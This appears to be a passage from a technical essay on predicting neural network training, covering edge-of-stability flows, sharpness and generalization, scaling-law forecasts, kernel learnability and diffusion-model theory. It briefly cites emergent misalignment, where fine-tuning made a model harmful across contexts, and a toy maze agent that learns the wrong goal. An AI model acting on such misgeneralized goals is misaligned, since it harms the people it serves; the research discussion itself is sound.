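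They tested the flows on six architectures, including convolutional networks, Transformers and Mamba (a state-space model), using a subset of CIFAR-10 and a synthetic sorting task. They started each optimizer and its flow from the same weights. The two generally stayed close, while ordinary smooth descent drifted away from the optimizer. The flows also matched the averaged loss curves, the networks' outputs and the size of the oscillations. In one vision Transformer trained at $\eta = 0.01$, the curvature along one direction reached the threshold of 200 around step 2,900, and the curvature along a second reached it around step 3,600. The flow stayed close to the network through both events.

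The central flows mostly predict a network's path through weight space at small scale, a much harder task than predicting one number. They become less accurate at high learning rates, after large spikes in training, and in networks with abrupt nonlinear functions such as ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero. They also tend to be less accurate with cross-entropy, the loss used for language models. Their derivation is informal, so the evidence for it is experimental. The central flow holds sharpness at exactly $2/\eta$, but real sharpness first overshoots this value and then swings around it. *Edge Flow* (2026) reproduces the swings by letting the size of the oscillation lag behind the sharpness.

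### Training on small batches

The central flow covers only full-batch training without momentum, whereas large models are trained with small batches and momentum. Small batches and high learning rates lower the sharpness, but under SGD the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value.

Under SGD, batch sharpness seems to settle at $2/\eta$. Batch sharpness is the average curvature of a batch's loss along that batch's gradient. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) attributes this finding to Andreyev and Beneventano, extends self-stabilization to noisy gradients, and derives the level at which ordinary sharpness should settle. *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability* (2026) describes that level as slightly below $2/\eta$, by an amount that depends on batch size. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*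 (2026) reports a comparable regime for SGD with momentum, which also depends on batch size.

These results extend the threshold to more realistic training but do not provide a central flow for that training. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues considered it unclear whether SGD even oscillates around a single predictable path.

### What the threshold and the flow say about the function learned

The threshold is $2/\eta$ for any dataset. At $\eta = 0.02$, a network that recognises digits and one that recognises cats will both settle near a sharpness of 100 if their sharpness rises that high.

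Networks that compute the same function can also differ in sharpness. Take a network with two weights and output $u\,v\,x$, and train it to output 1 on the input $x = 1$, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(uv - 1)^2$. Any pair of weights with $uv = 1$ solves the task, and all such pairs give the same output on every input. The sharpness at these solutions is $u^2 + v^2$, which is 2 for $u = v = 1$ and 100.01 for $u = 10$ and $v = 0.1$. At $\eta = 0.02$, the first solution is stable and the second is just over the threshold.

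The central flow gives a different kind of prediction because it includes the gradient of the actual loss, which depends on all the training data. It predicts the network's weights and therefore its outputs on any input, including off-distribution inputs. In principle, a researcher could use the central flow to simulate the maze agent's training and then test the simulated agent on blue doors.

But the simulation takes more computation than the training it simulates, so a developer would learn the result sooner by training the agent. Each step requires computing the sharpest directions and the gradients of their curvatures, which has restricted the simulation to small networks and datasets. The flow removes the oscillations but doesn't reduce the result of training to a few quantities that would indicate which objective the agent will acquire. Cohen and colleagues show that the learning rate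 controls a sharpness penalty, but they acknowledge that their theory "does not tell us how this sharpness penalty affects learning".

### Do flatter solutions generalize better?

If low sharpness reliably went with good performance on new data, the threshold would be informative about what a network learns. The idea that the two go together dates from the 1990s. The intuition is that the loss on new data resembles the training loss but is slightly shifted, and a small shift can raise the loss much more at the bottom of a narrow valley than at the bottom of a wide one.

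*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) reviews the evidence. Keskar and colleagues (2016) found that networks trained on large batches generalized worse and had sharper minima. Jiang and colleagues (2020) found a strong correlation between sharpness and generalization across many small image networks, though critics argued that the study's method could hide failures. Sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights change slightly, often improves accuracy on new data.

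The two-weight network illustrates the main theoretical objection, which Dinh and colleagues raised in 2017. Rescaling the weights can change the sharpness without changing the function, so sharpness alone cannot determine how well a network generalizes. Adaptive sharpness addresses this by measuring how much the loss rises when each weight changes in proportion to its size. By this measure, the two solutions above are equally sharp.

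Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on modern networks and found that it did not predict generalization well either. Among 56 vision Transformers trained on ImageNet, its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative. In several of their experiments, sharper networks consistently did better on out-of-distribution data, contrary to the argument that flatter valleys generalize better. Sharpness did correlate with training settings such as the learning rate, which helped generalization in some experiments and harmed it in others. Some of the earlier correlations between sharpness and generalization may therefore have arisen because the learning rate affects both.

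Even when flatness helps a network generalize, the behavior that generalizes may be undesirable. In emergent misalignment, for example, the more stable solution was the one that made the model harmful across contexts.

### Which examples benefit at the edge of stability

Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, offer a possible reason for the conflicting results. The sharpness penalty affects different parts of the training data differently. For a group of examples with average loss $\ell$, it changes the loss at a rate proportional to

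$$-\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\nabla\ell \cdot \nabla S$$

For the whole dataset this equals $+\alpha^2/\beta$, so the penalty slows learning overall. If it speeds up learning on one group, it must slow learning on others by more.

The researchers trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks. They tracked four groups of 50 images: typical, ambiguous, mislabelled, and outliers they made by shifting images far from the average of the opposite class. When sharpness reached $2/\eta$, they split the run in two and halved the learning rate in one copy, which raised that copy's threshold and took it off the edge. They then compared the copies at equal values of learning rate times steps. The copy that stayed at the edge learned the outliers and mislabelled images faster, and the other copy learned the typical and ambiguous images faster.

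A group benefited if its gradient pointed along the sharpest direction and did not fade during training. Shifting each outlier the same distance in a random direction left the gradients unaligned and largely removed the advantage. With cross-entropy, gradients fade once the network assigns a high probability to the right answer, and only the mislabelled images still benefited.

On the harder task of telling cats from dogs, the ambiguous images lined up best with the sharpest direction, and staying at the edge of stability made the network more robust to small, deliberate changes to those images. When the researchers shifted the outliers further, these lined up best instead. Staying at the edge then reduced this robustness but improved performance on strongly shifted test images. Whether the limit on sharpness helped or harmed off-distribution performance therefore depended on the training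 data.

This is closer to a theory of what a network learns than the threshold is, but the evidence is preliminary. The robustness and off-distribution results come from one run per condition, and the trade-off between groups weakened as the number of classes grew. The learning rate could matter in the maze example if the result extends to agents. If a few training mazes had blue doors, only those would separate "reach doors" from "reach red things", and the learning rate might affect how quickly the agent learned from them.

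## Forecasting loss, and from loss to performance on tasks

The best-known forecasts in deep learning fit a curve to the losses of small models and extend it to predict the loss of a model trained with thousands of times more computation. These forecasts can be very accurate. But users care about what a model can do, and predicting abilities from loss is much less reliable.

### The scaling law

The usual formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022, is

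$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and the dataset become, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the loss due to limited size and limited data.

Suppose a developer's small runs give $E = 1.7$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.3$, and that for a model with 1 billion weights and 20 billion tokens the other two terms are 0.5 each. That model's loss is 2.7. Since $10^{-0.3}$ is about 0.5, ten times more weights halve the size term and ten times more data halve the data term. A model with 100 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens should therefore reach

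$$1.7 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 1.95$$

With 100 times the weights and 100 times the tokens, this run needs 10,000 times as much compute. Enlarging only the model would leave the data term at 0.5, so the loss could never fall below 2.2.

Small errors in the exponents matter over such a distance. If both were really 0.25, the large model's loss would be 2.02.

All five constants come from fitting, because nobody can yet derive the exponents in general. Simon and colleagues classify scaling laws as empirical laws, alongside Kepler's laws and Boyle's law.

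### Calculating an exponent from text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) calculate the data exponent $\beta$ from two properties of the training text. They say that no earlier theory could predict scaling exponents for a modern language model trained on natural language.

One property is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance $n$ between them. It falls roughly as $n^{-c}$. In a dataset of $D$ tokens, the random error in a measured correlation is about $D^{-1/2}$, and a model can't learn from correlations weaker than that. Setting the two equal gives the longest useful distance:

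$$n^* = D^{1/(2c)}$$

The other property is how much a longer context helps. The conditional entropy is the lowest loss that any model could reach if it saw only the previous $n$ tokens, and it approaches its floor as $n^{-\gamma}$. If the model makes good use of everything within $n^*$, its loss above the floor is about $(n^*)^{-\gamma}$, which equals $D^{-\gamma/(2c)}$. The data exponent is therefore

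$$\beta = \frac{\gamma}{2c}$$

For TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured $\gamma = 0.325$ and $c = 0.88$, which gives $\beta = 0.185$. For Wikipedia text, the values are 0.265 and 0.94, which give 0.141. Ten times more data should therefore reduce the loss above the floor by 35% for the stories and 28% for Wikipedia. They trained small GPT-2 and Llama-style models from scratch on slices of both datasets, and the measured exponents were compatible with the predictions. The Wikipedia prediction was easier to meet because its margin was wide, at ±0.025.

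This is much closer to a calculation from first principles than to a fitted curve, but it still needs a trained model. One can measure correlations by counting in a text, but not entropies, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. The researchers therefore estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of well-trained models. Several architectures gave the same value, which suggests that $\gamma$ is a property of the text. The theory covers only runs in which data, rather than model size or compute, limits the loss. The tests reached useful distances of a few tens of tokens, while current models can read more than 100,000.

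Unlike μP's exponents, this one depends on the data, but very little on their meaning. If "safe" and "dangerous" are each a single token, a model trained on a dataset with the two words swapped throughout would describe poisons as safe. The theory would still predict the same exponent, because the swap doesn't change the entropies or the strength of the correlations.

### Loss curves that collapse onto one

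The scaling law also implies that the training curves of the two models in the example above coincide when each model's loss above the floor is divided by its final value and plotted against the fraction of training completed. After a tenth of its training, the small model's data term is twice its final value, so its loss is $0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5$ above the floor, compared with 1.0 at the end. The large model's loss at the same stage is $0.125 + 0.25 = 0.375$ above the floor, compared with 0.25 at the end, so the ratio is 1.5 for both models.

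Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* that curves of this form collapse exactly when the amount of data grows with model size at the most compute-efficient rate. They then tested for this in Transformers with 10 to 80 million weights, trained on chess games and on images coded as tokens. The learning rate usually falls during training, which makes loss curves depart from a simple power law, but the curves still collapsed. For much of the run, the collapsed curves differed less between model sizes than between runs of one model with different random seeds.

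The models used μP. When the researchers replaced it with the same learning rate at every width in a simpler network, the curves separated, even among small networks whose final losses were virtually identical. The collapse is therefore a more sensitive test of whether settings scale correctly than the final loss is. It can't be used to forecast the final loss, because rescaling the curve requires that number. The largest Transformer was only eight times the size of the smallest.

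### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast that the company made before it knew the result. Its engineers fitted

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

where $C$ is training compute, to the losses of models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the prediction shortly after the large run began and used none of its partial results. The loss was for predicting the company's own internal code, which was not in the training data. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss very closely. OpenAI withheld the model's size and its training compute, so outsiders can't redo the fit.

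The engineers also forecast a measure of ability. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and the pass rate on a problem is the fraction of a model's attempts that solve it. They assumed that the average of the logarithm of the pass rate follows a power law:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log(\text{pass rate})] = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $k$ are new constants, fitted to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The engineers left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered the predictions before training ended. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, which is the one shown in the published graph. OpenAI reports that the forecasts for four of the other groups were almost as accurate, and that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

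This forecast succeeded, but only for problems that smaller models could solve at least occasionally. The method uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero, and very low pass rates take an enormous number of attempts to measure. It therefore can't predict an ability that small models lack entirely. It also predicts an average over problems, and OpenAI notes that performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse with scale.

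The same report includes a case where extrapolation would have failed. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one of these tasks, hindsight neglect, the model must judge whether a person was right to take a bet. In one question, Michael can play a game with a 91% chance of losing 900 dollars and a 9% chance of winning 5. Taking this bet is a bad decision even if Michael happens to win, because it loses about 819 dollars on average. Among OpenAI's earlier models, accuracy on the task fell as the models grew. GPT-4 reversed the trend, whereas extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted an even lower score.

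An outsider's forecast of GPT-4's performance shows how error can grow in the step from loss to score. *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions*, a forum post, reviews the forecast, which estimated GPT-4's loss in advance and inferred from it a score of 79.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. The previous record was 75.2%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. The forecast correctly predicted that GPT-4 would break the record, but it predicted less than half of the improvement.

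### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

Many scores have a threshold. Suppose a maths problem takes ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and only a correct final answer counts. The score is then $p^{10}$. If $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the score goes from 0.1% to 3%, which is barely visible on a test of a hundred problems. An equal rise in $p$, to 0.9, lifts the score to 35%. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the small models' scores are all too close to zero to show a trend. Researchers call this sudden appearance of an ability "emergence".

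Accuracy on multiple-choice tests is also hard to forecast because it depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options, a problem that Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* A model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability. Suppose the correct one of four options gets 0.4. The model is right if the other three get 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them gets 0.6. Even a perfect forecast of the correct option's probability wouldn't be enough to distinguish these cases.

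Schaeffer and colleagues studied five model families on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how strongly the score correlated with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. It was above 0.75 for only 40% when the score was that answer's share of the probability given to the available options. The correlations were weaker still for accuracy, which only records whether the correct option was the most probable. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

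Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because there is no reason to expect the fluctuations' effects on accuracy to cancel as ordinary noise would. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect depends on whether either was close to overtaking the correct one. A forecaster would therefore need to predict the probabilities of the wrong options separately for each question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together with compute, which might make this possible, but for a given probability of the right option, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude.

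Different tasks also depend on different skills, which need not improve together. On the hindsight neglect task, a model that has learned to judge people's decisions by their results will do badly until it also learns to compare odds. This is a plausible explanation of the reversal, though OpenAI's report doesn't test it. The average loss over billions of tokens doesn't separately measure when a model learns to compare odds.

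### How often forecasts of task performance succeed

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. They counted a task as predictable if performance plotted against a simple transformation of the loss was close to a straight line. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, qualified. On the rest, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or showed no trend.

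They also compared two studies that had ten tasks in common. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in the other, which used a different number of answer options. The choice of text for measuring the loss also mattered. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, one training dataset looked better than another when the loss was measured on web pages, but worse when it was measured on code.

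The 39% isn't necessarily a fixed property of language models. A sudden jump counted as irregular, although an S-shaped curve might have fitted it. One of the two studies found no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues limit their claim to current practice and say that better methods may overcome the difficulties.

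Two other groups got better results with conflicting methods. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) forecast accuracy in two stages. They trained 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion weights and used the scaling law to predict task loss, which measures how low a probability a model assigns to the task's correct answers. They then converted task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. Training the small models took about 1% of the compute used for the two target models, which had 7 billion and 13 billion weights. On four of eight tasks, the predictions were within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy for both targets, and the average error over all eight was about 4 points. When the researchers predicted accuracy directly from model size and the amount of training data, the average error was over 30 points.

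Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found the opposite. They trained 130 models of up to 17 billion weights at Apple, with learning rates transferred by a simplified μP, and fitted accuracy $Q$ directly to training compute:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

If a model scores 37%, $-\log Q$ is 1. With $\alpha = 0.1$, using a thousand times as much compute halves this to 0.5, or a score of 61%. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast used nearly the same formula but averaged the logarithms over problems. On twelve benchmarks, the direct forecasts were off by 2 points on average and by 5.6 at worst. In a comparison of the two methods, the two-stage method had a relative error of more than 6%, against 2% for the simple law. The two-stage method often fitted the small models better but extrapolated worse,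 which Krajewski and colleagues attribute to errors in the first stage growing in the second.

The conflict probably comes from how far each group extrapolated. Krajewski and colleagues predicted models with at most 6.7 times the compute of those they had fitted. They kept the ratio of tokens to weights fixed, corrected multiple-choice scores for guessing and left out models within 5 points of chance. Bhagia and colleagues predicted models with roughly 80 and 200 times the compute of their largest small model, and with far more tokens per weight than any of the small models. They had also set aside two tasks because the results were too noisy, and neither study shows that an arbitrary task is predictable.

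Both methods also assume that the training data stay the same. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on web text alone, the law still fitted general question answering, but scores on mathematics and code were at chance.

### Forecasting tasks that small models fail

If every small model scores zero on a task, one can make the task easier until they score above zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) does this by giving the model part of the solution. One method shows the first part of a worked answer, another shows the whole answer with random words hidden, and a third lets a stronger model influence the choice of each token. The hint strength $H$ is zero for the original task.

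Accuracy rose smoothly with hint strength $H$, even for models that scored near zero without hints, and a stronger hint had much the same effect as a larger model. The researchers could therefore fit accuracy as a single S-shaped function of a weighted sum of $H$ and the logarithm of model scale. Setting $H = 0$ gives the forecast for the unaided task.

They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using models trained with at most $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations. The target model was trained with a thousand times more compute and solved 25.9% of the problems. The hinted forecast was within 3 percentage points of this, while an ordinary fit to the same small models missed by 13. Across several model families, on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

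This is the strongest reply so far to the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable. It uses an easier task, where others had tried smoother metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that one such metric, the Brier score, did not restore the predictability lost with accuracy. But two of the three methods need a reference solution, and the third needs a stronger model, which was given the solution in the GSM8K test. The developer must already know which ability to look for and what counts as success.

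*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) forecasts with a neural network instead of a simple formula. The network is trained on the records of published models, and it predicts a model's future accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped law. Part of this advantage comes from using the losses of individual tokens, because averaging them loses information. The method needs data from the early part of the run it forecasts, so developers can't use it before training starts.

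### What an average hides

Suppose 1% of the tokens in the test text depend mainly on ability A and another 1% on ability B. The table shows two ways the large model could meet its forecast loss of 1.95.

| | Share of tokens | Small model | Large model, first case | Large model, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability A | 1% | 2.70 | 0.95 | 2.95 |
| Ability B | 1% | 2.70 | 2.95 | 0.95 |
| Everything else | 98% | 2.70 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
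| Average loss | 100% | 2.70 | 1.95 | 1.95 |

A loss of 2.70 means that the model gives the correct token a probability of about 7%. In the first case, the probability is 39% where ability A matters and 5% where ability B does. In the second case, these two figures are swapped, but the loss forecast is exactly right in both cases.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss tend to have similar abilities if they trained on the same mixture of data, even when their sizes or architectures differ. Each task has its own curve linking loss to ability. These curves vary greatly, and ability need not always rise as loss falls, but measuring a task's curve makes it possible to forecast performance on that task from loss. However, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with identical loss can perform quite differently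 on tasks.

The less often an ability or disposition matters in the test text, the less the average loss constrains it. If it matters for one token in 10,000, the loss on those tokens could rise by 2 while the average rose by 0.0002. In the worked example, an error of 0.05 in the exponents shifted the forecast by more than 300 times that amount.

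## Predicting which function a network learns

A few aggregate theories predict the function a network learns, not just its average loss, and one of them predicts individual outputs. These theories are the strongest evidence against the view that aggregate theory can predict only quantities that don't depend on what the network learns.

### Kernel regression

In the neural tangent limit, a very wide network's features stay frozen, and training acts only through the kernel $K(x, x')$, which measures how similar two inputs are. One can then skip the training steps and write down the final function. Suppose the network starts with an output of zero and trains on examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with squared error until it fits them. It ends at

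$$\hat f(x) = \sum_{i,j} K(x, x_i)\,\big[(\mathbf{K} + \delta I)^{-1}\big]_{ij}\; y_j$$

where $\mathbf{K}$ is the table of similarities between the training examples and $y_j$ is the correct output for example $j$. The ridge penalty $\delta$ discourages large weights and is zero in plain training. Statisticians call this method kernel regression.

To see which targets such a network learns easily, theorists split the target into eigenfunctions of the kernel. A function $\phi_i$ is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ if averaging $K(x, x')\,\phi_i(x')$ over inputs $x'$ from the data gives $\lambda_i\,\phi_i(x)$. For points on a circle and a kernel that depends only on distance, the eigenfunctions are waves, and slow waves usually have larger eigenvalues than fast ones. Any target is a sum $\sum_i v_i \phi_i$ with coefficients $v_i$.

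Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, calculated how much of each component the network acquires from $n$ random examples. They call this the component's learnability. It runs from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything), and it is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \kappa}, \qquad \text{where } \kappa \text{ solves} \qquad \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \kappa} + \frac{\delta}{\kappa} = n$$

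The constant $\kappa$ is the same for every component and falls as the number of examples grows. The network almost completely learns components with eigenvalues far above $\kappa$ and misses those with eigenvalues far below it.

For a kernel with eigenvalues 9, 1, 1 and 1/9, two examples and no ridge penalty give $\kappa = 1$ and learnabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 2 as the condition requires. A third example lowers $\kappa$ to about 0.2. Most of the improvement is in the two middle components, because the network had already learned most of the first component and the last is still hard to learn.

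Simon, Dickens and colleagues proved that, without a ridge penalty, the learnabilities of any complete set of components add up to exactly the number of examples. A kernel that is better at learning some functions must therefore be worse at learning others.

The same quantities give the average squared error on new data. For a target without noise it is

$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{n}{n - \sum_i \mathcal{L}_i^2}\; \sum_i (1 - \mathcal{L}_i)^2\, v_i^2$$

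The table applies this to the example, treating each component in turn as the whole target. The formulas for learnability and error are approximations and are rough with only four components, but the pattern is right.

| Eigenvalue | Learnability, 2 examples | Learnability, 3 examples | Error, 2 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
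| 1/9 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 2.38 |

A network that always outputs zero would have an error of 1. After training on two examples, the network has an error above 1 on the last component, because it fits the examples with the components it learns more easily.

The theory can also show that a function is impractical to learn. One example is determining whether an odd number of 21 switches are on. The kernel of any very wide fully connected network (one in which every unit receives input from the entire previous layer) has a limited total learnability, which this function shares with about a million others that are at least as easy to learn. Getting the error below 0.01 therefore requires at least 940,000 examples, out of 2.1 million possible inputs.

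### How well the kernel predictions match trained networks

Simon, Dickens and colleagues compared the formulas with real networks that had four hidden layers of 500 units each. They trained the networks to fit eigenfunctions on a circle, a sphere and a set of binary strings, and to distinguish two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images. They report good agreement in every case for both learnability and error, though they show it in plots and don't summarize it with an overall number. In one experiment, the agreement held for networks only 20 units wide.

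For images, they had to estimate the eigenvalues numerically from a large sample of the data. In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method, which starts by measuring the variance $\gamma_i$ of the images along each principal direction. The eigenfunctions are approximately polynomials in the coordinates along these directions. Each eigenvalue is the product of the variances for the directions in its polynomial, times a constant that depends on the kernel and the polynomial's degree.

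Suppose two directions have variances 0.5 and 0.1 and all the constants are 1. A linear function of the first direction has eigenvalue 0.5, a quadratic one $0.5^2 = 0.25$, and a linear function of the second direction 0.1. The network therefore learns the quadratic function of the first direction before the linear function of the second.

The proof covers only normally distributed data, but real images were close enough for its predictions to hold. Karkada and colleagues used the variances and a polynomial breakdown of the correct labels to predict how the error of kernel regression falls with the number of examples on SVHN, ImageNet and CIFAR-5m, a much larger relative of CIFAR-10. The method applies to kernels that do not change when the input is rotated, such as those of fully connected networks. It does not cover convolutional networks, which treat neighbouring pixels specially.

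These results assume that the kernel stays fixed. In a network with feature learning, the kernel adapts to the target during training, so its initial eigenvalues no longer determine the error. The limit on total learnability no longer applies either, since the network can in effect use a different kernel for each target. Karkada and colleagues trained feature-learning fully connected networks on CIFAR-5m and found that the networks still learned the polynomials in the predicted order. Predicting the order is a weaker success than predicting the error, and the theory's loss of accuracy matters because large models depend on feature learning.

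### Doors and red things under a fixed kernel

Simon, Dickens and colleagues suggest using such tools to ask whether a kernel method learns a desired function or an undesirable but simpler one. The maze agent's problem has a version small enough to solve by hand. Describe an object by two numbers, $r$ (1 if it is red, otherwise 0) and $d$ (1 if it is a door, otherwise 0), and let the kernel be

$$K(x, x') = 9\,r r' + d\,d'$$

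The network trains only on red doors, for which the correct output is 1. The similarity of a red door to itself is 10, so the formula for $\hat f$ gives

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{9r + d}{10}$$

A red door scores 1, a red object that is not a door scores 0.9, and a blue door scores only 0.1, so the network has learned to score red things highly. If the larger coefficient were on the door term instead of the red term, the network would have learned to score doors highly, with exactly the same training record.

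So a theory that tracks no individual weights can distinguish the two dispositions off-distribution. The learnability formula isn't enough on its own, because it averages over inputs like those in training. The answer comes from the kernel, which depends on the architecture and on how the input encodes colour and shape. We chose the kernel in this toy problem, but for a real agent someone would have to compute it, and it would have to stay roughly fixed during training.

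### Predicting individual generated images

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. During training, researchers add random noise to each image, in amounts from slight to overwhelming, and the network learns to estimate that noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise, then repeatedly estimates the noise and removes a little of it.

The perfect solution to this task would be useless. Suppose a noisy image $z$ comes from shrinking a training image by a factor $s$ and adding noise with variance $1 - s^2$. The best guess at the original is an average over all the training images $u$, with weights

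$$w_u \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z - s\,u\rVert^2}{2\,(1 - s^2)}\right)$$

The training image nearest to $z$ gets the most weight, so the next step moves $z$ closer to it, which increases its weight further. The process ends in an exact copy of a training image. Real diffusion models make new images, so they must deviate systematically from the perfect solution.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, traced the shortfall to two restrictions. A convolutional network computes each pixel from a limited neighbourhood (locality), and it applies the same rule everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output (translation symmetry). They worked out the best solution that obeys both restrictions. This solution has the same form as the perfect one but treats each pixel separately. It compares the patch around a pixel with every patch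 of the same size, at any position, in the training images, and moves the pixel towards a weighted average of those patches' central pixels.

Distant pixels can now follow different training images, and the result is a mosaic of patches. Kamb and Ganguli proved that if the process settles, each pixel takes the value of the central pixel in the training patch most similar to its surroundings. Suppose the training set contains two images, one all black and one all white, and the patches are 3 × 3 pixels. The theory then predicts that the model can generate every black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of its 3 × 3 patch. Stripes two pixels wide meet this condition, but a lone white pixel on black does not.

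Besides locality and symmetry, the theory needs the patch size at each step to make a prediction. Kamb and Ganguli measured this size on the trained network, where it starts large and shrinks to 3 × 3, because they cannot calculate it in advance. The the edges of the image also break the symmetry, because most convolutional networks surround the image with zeros, which effectively give pixels near the edge information about their position. The theory accounts for this by matching edge patches only with training patches at the same distance from the edge.

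They then gave the theory and the trained network the same random noise and compared the two images produced. They did this 100 times for each combination of network and dataset. The table shows the median $r^2$ between the pixel values, which is 1 for a perfect match. The baseline is the perfect solution, which copies training images. FashionMNIST contains small pictures of clothes, and CelebA contains pictures of celebrities' faces. ResNet and UNet are two convolutional designs.

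| Dataset | ResNet, theory | ResNet, baseline | UNet, theory | UNet, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

The baseline is already high for the clothing images, so the CIFAR-10 and CelebA results are more impressive. Agreement also depends on how many steps the network takes to remove the noise. The networks in the table took 150 steps. With 20 steps, the UNet's figure on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.90 to 0.82, and Kamb and Ganguli have no explanation for the drop.

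The theory also reproduces some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process, the patches are less than about 5 pixels wide, so each part of the image turns into a leg or not regardless of how many legs there are elsewhere.

The UNet trained on faces is an exception. A version of the theory with locality but no translation symmetry fits it better, with an $r^2$ of 0.90 instead of 0.85. The ResNet computes each pixel from at most 17 × 17 pixels of a 32 × 32 image, but the UNet can use the whole image, including cues to each pixel's position. Position is useful for faces because eyes and mouths are nearly always in the same places. The UNet could break the symmetry on every dataset, but it did so throughout the image only on faces. A theorist therefore could not have known from the architecture alone which version of the theory to use.

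Attention breaks the locality assumption, since it passes information between distant parts of an image. Kamb and Ganguli compared their theory with a published UNet that has attention layers, trained on CIFAR-10. The median $r^2$ dropped to 0.77, still well above the baseline of 0.48. In many cases the network seemed to have formed a recognisable object out of the mosaic that the theory predicted, so the theory's errors lie largely in the features that make the object recognisable.

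These predictions depend on what the network learned. But the theory is only partly aggregate, because it ignores individual weights but uses every patch of every training image. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) raises the possibility of a simpler description, in which the training data enter only through a few parameters.

### The geometry of word representations

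The third case predicts what a network represents internally. Word2Vec learns its word vectors from how often words appear near each other. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced its loss with a polynomial approximation, adjusted how much each pair of words counts, and solved the training exactly. With their simplest weighting, the solution depends on the table

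$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

where $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur close together. An entry is 0 if two words meet only as often as chance would have it, and 1 if they meet three times as often.

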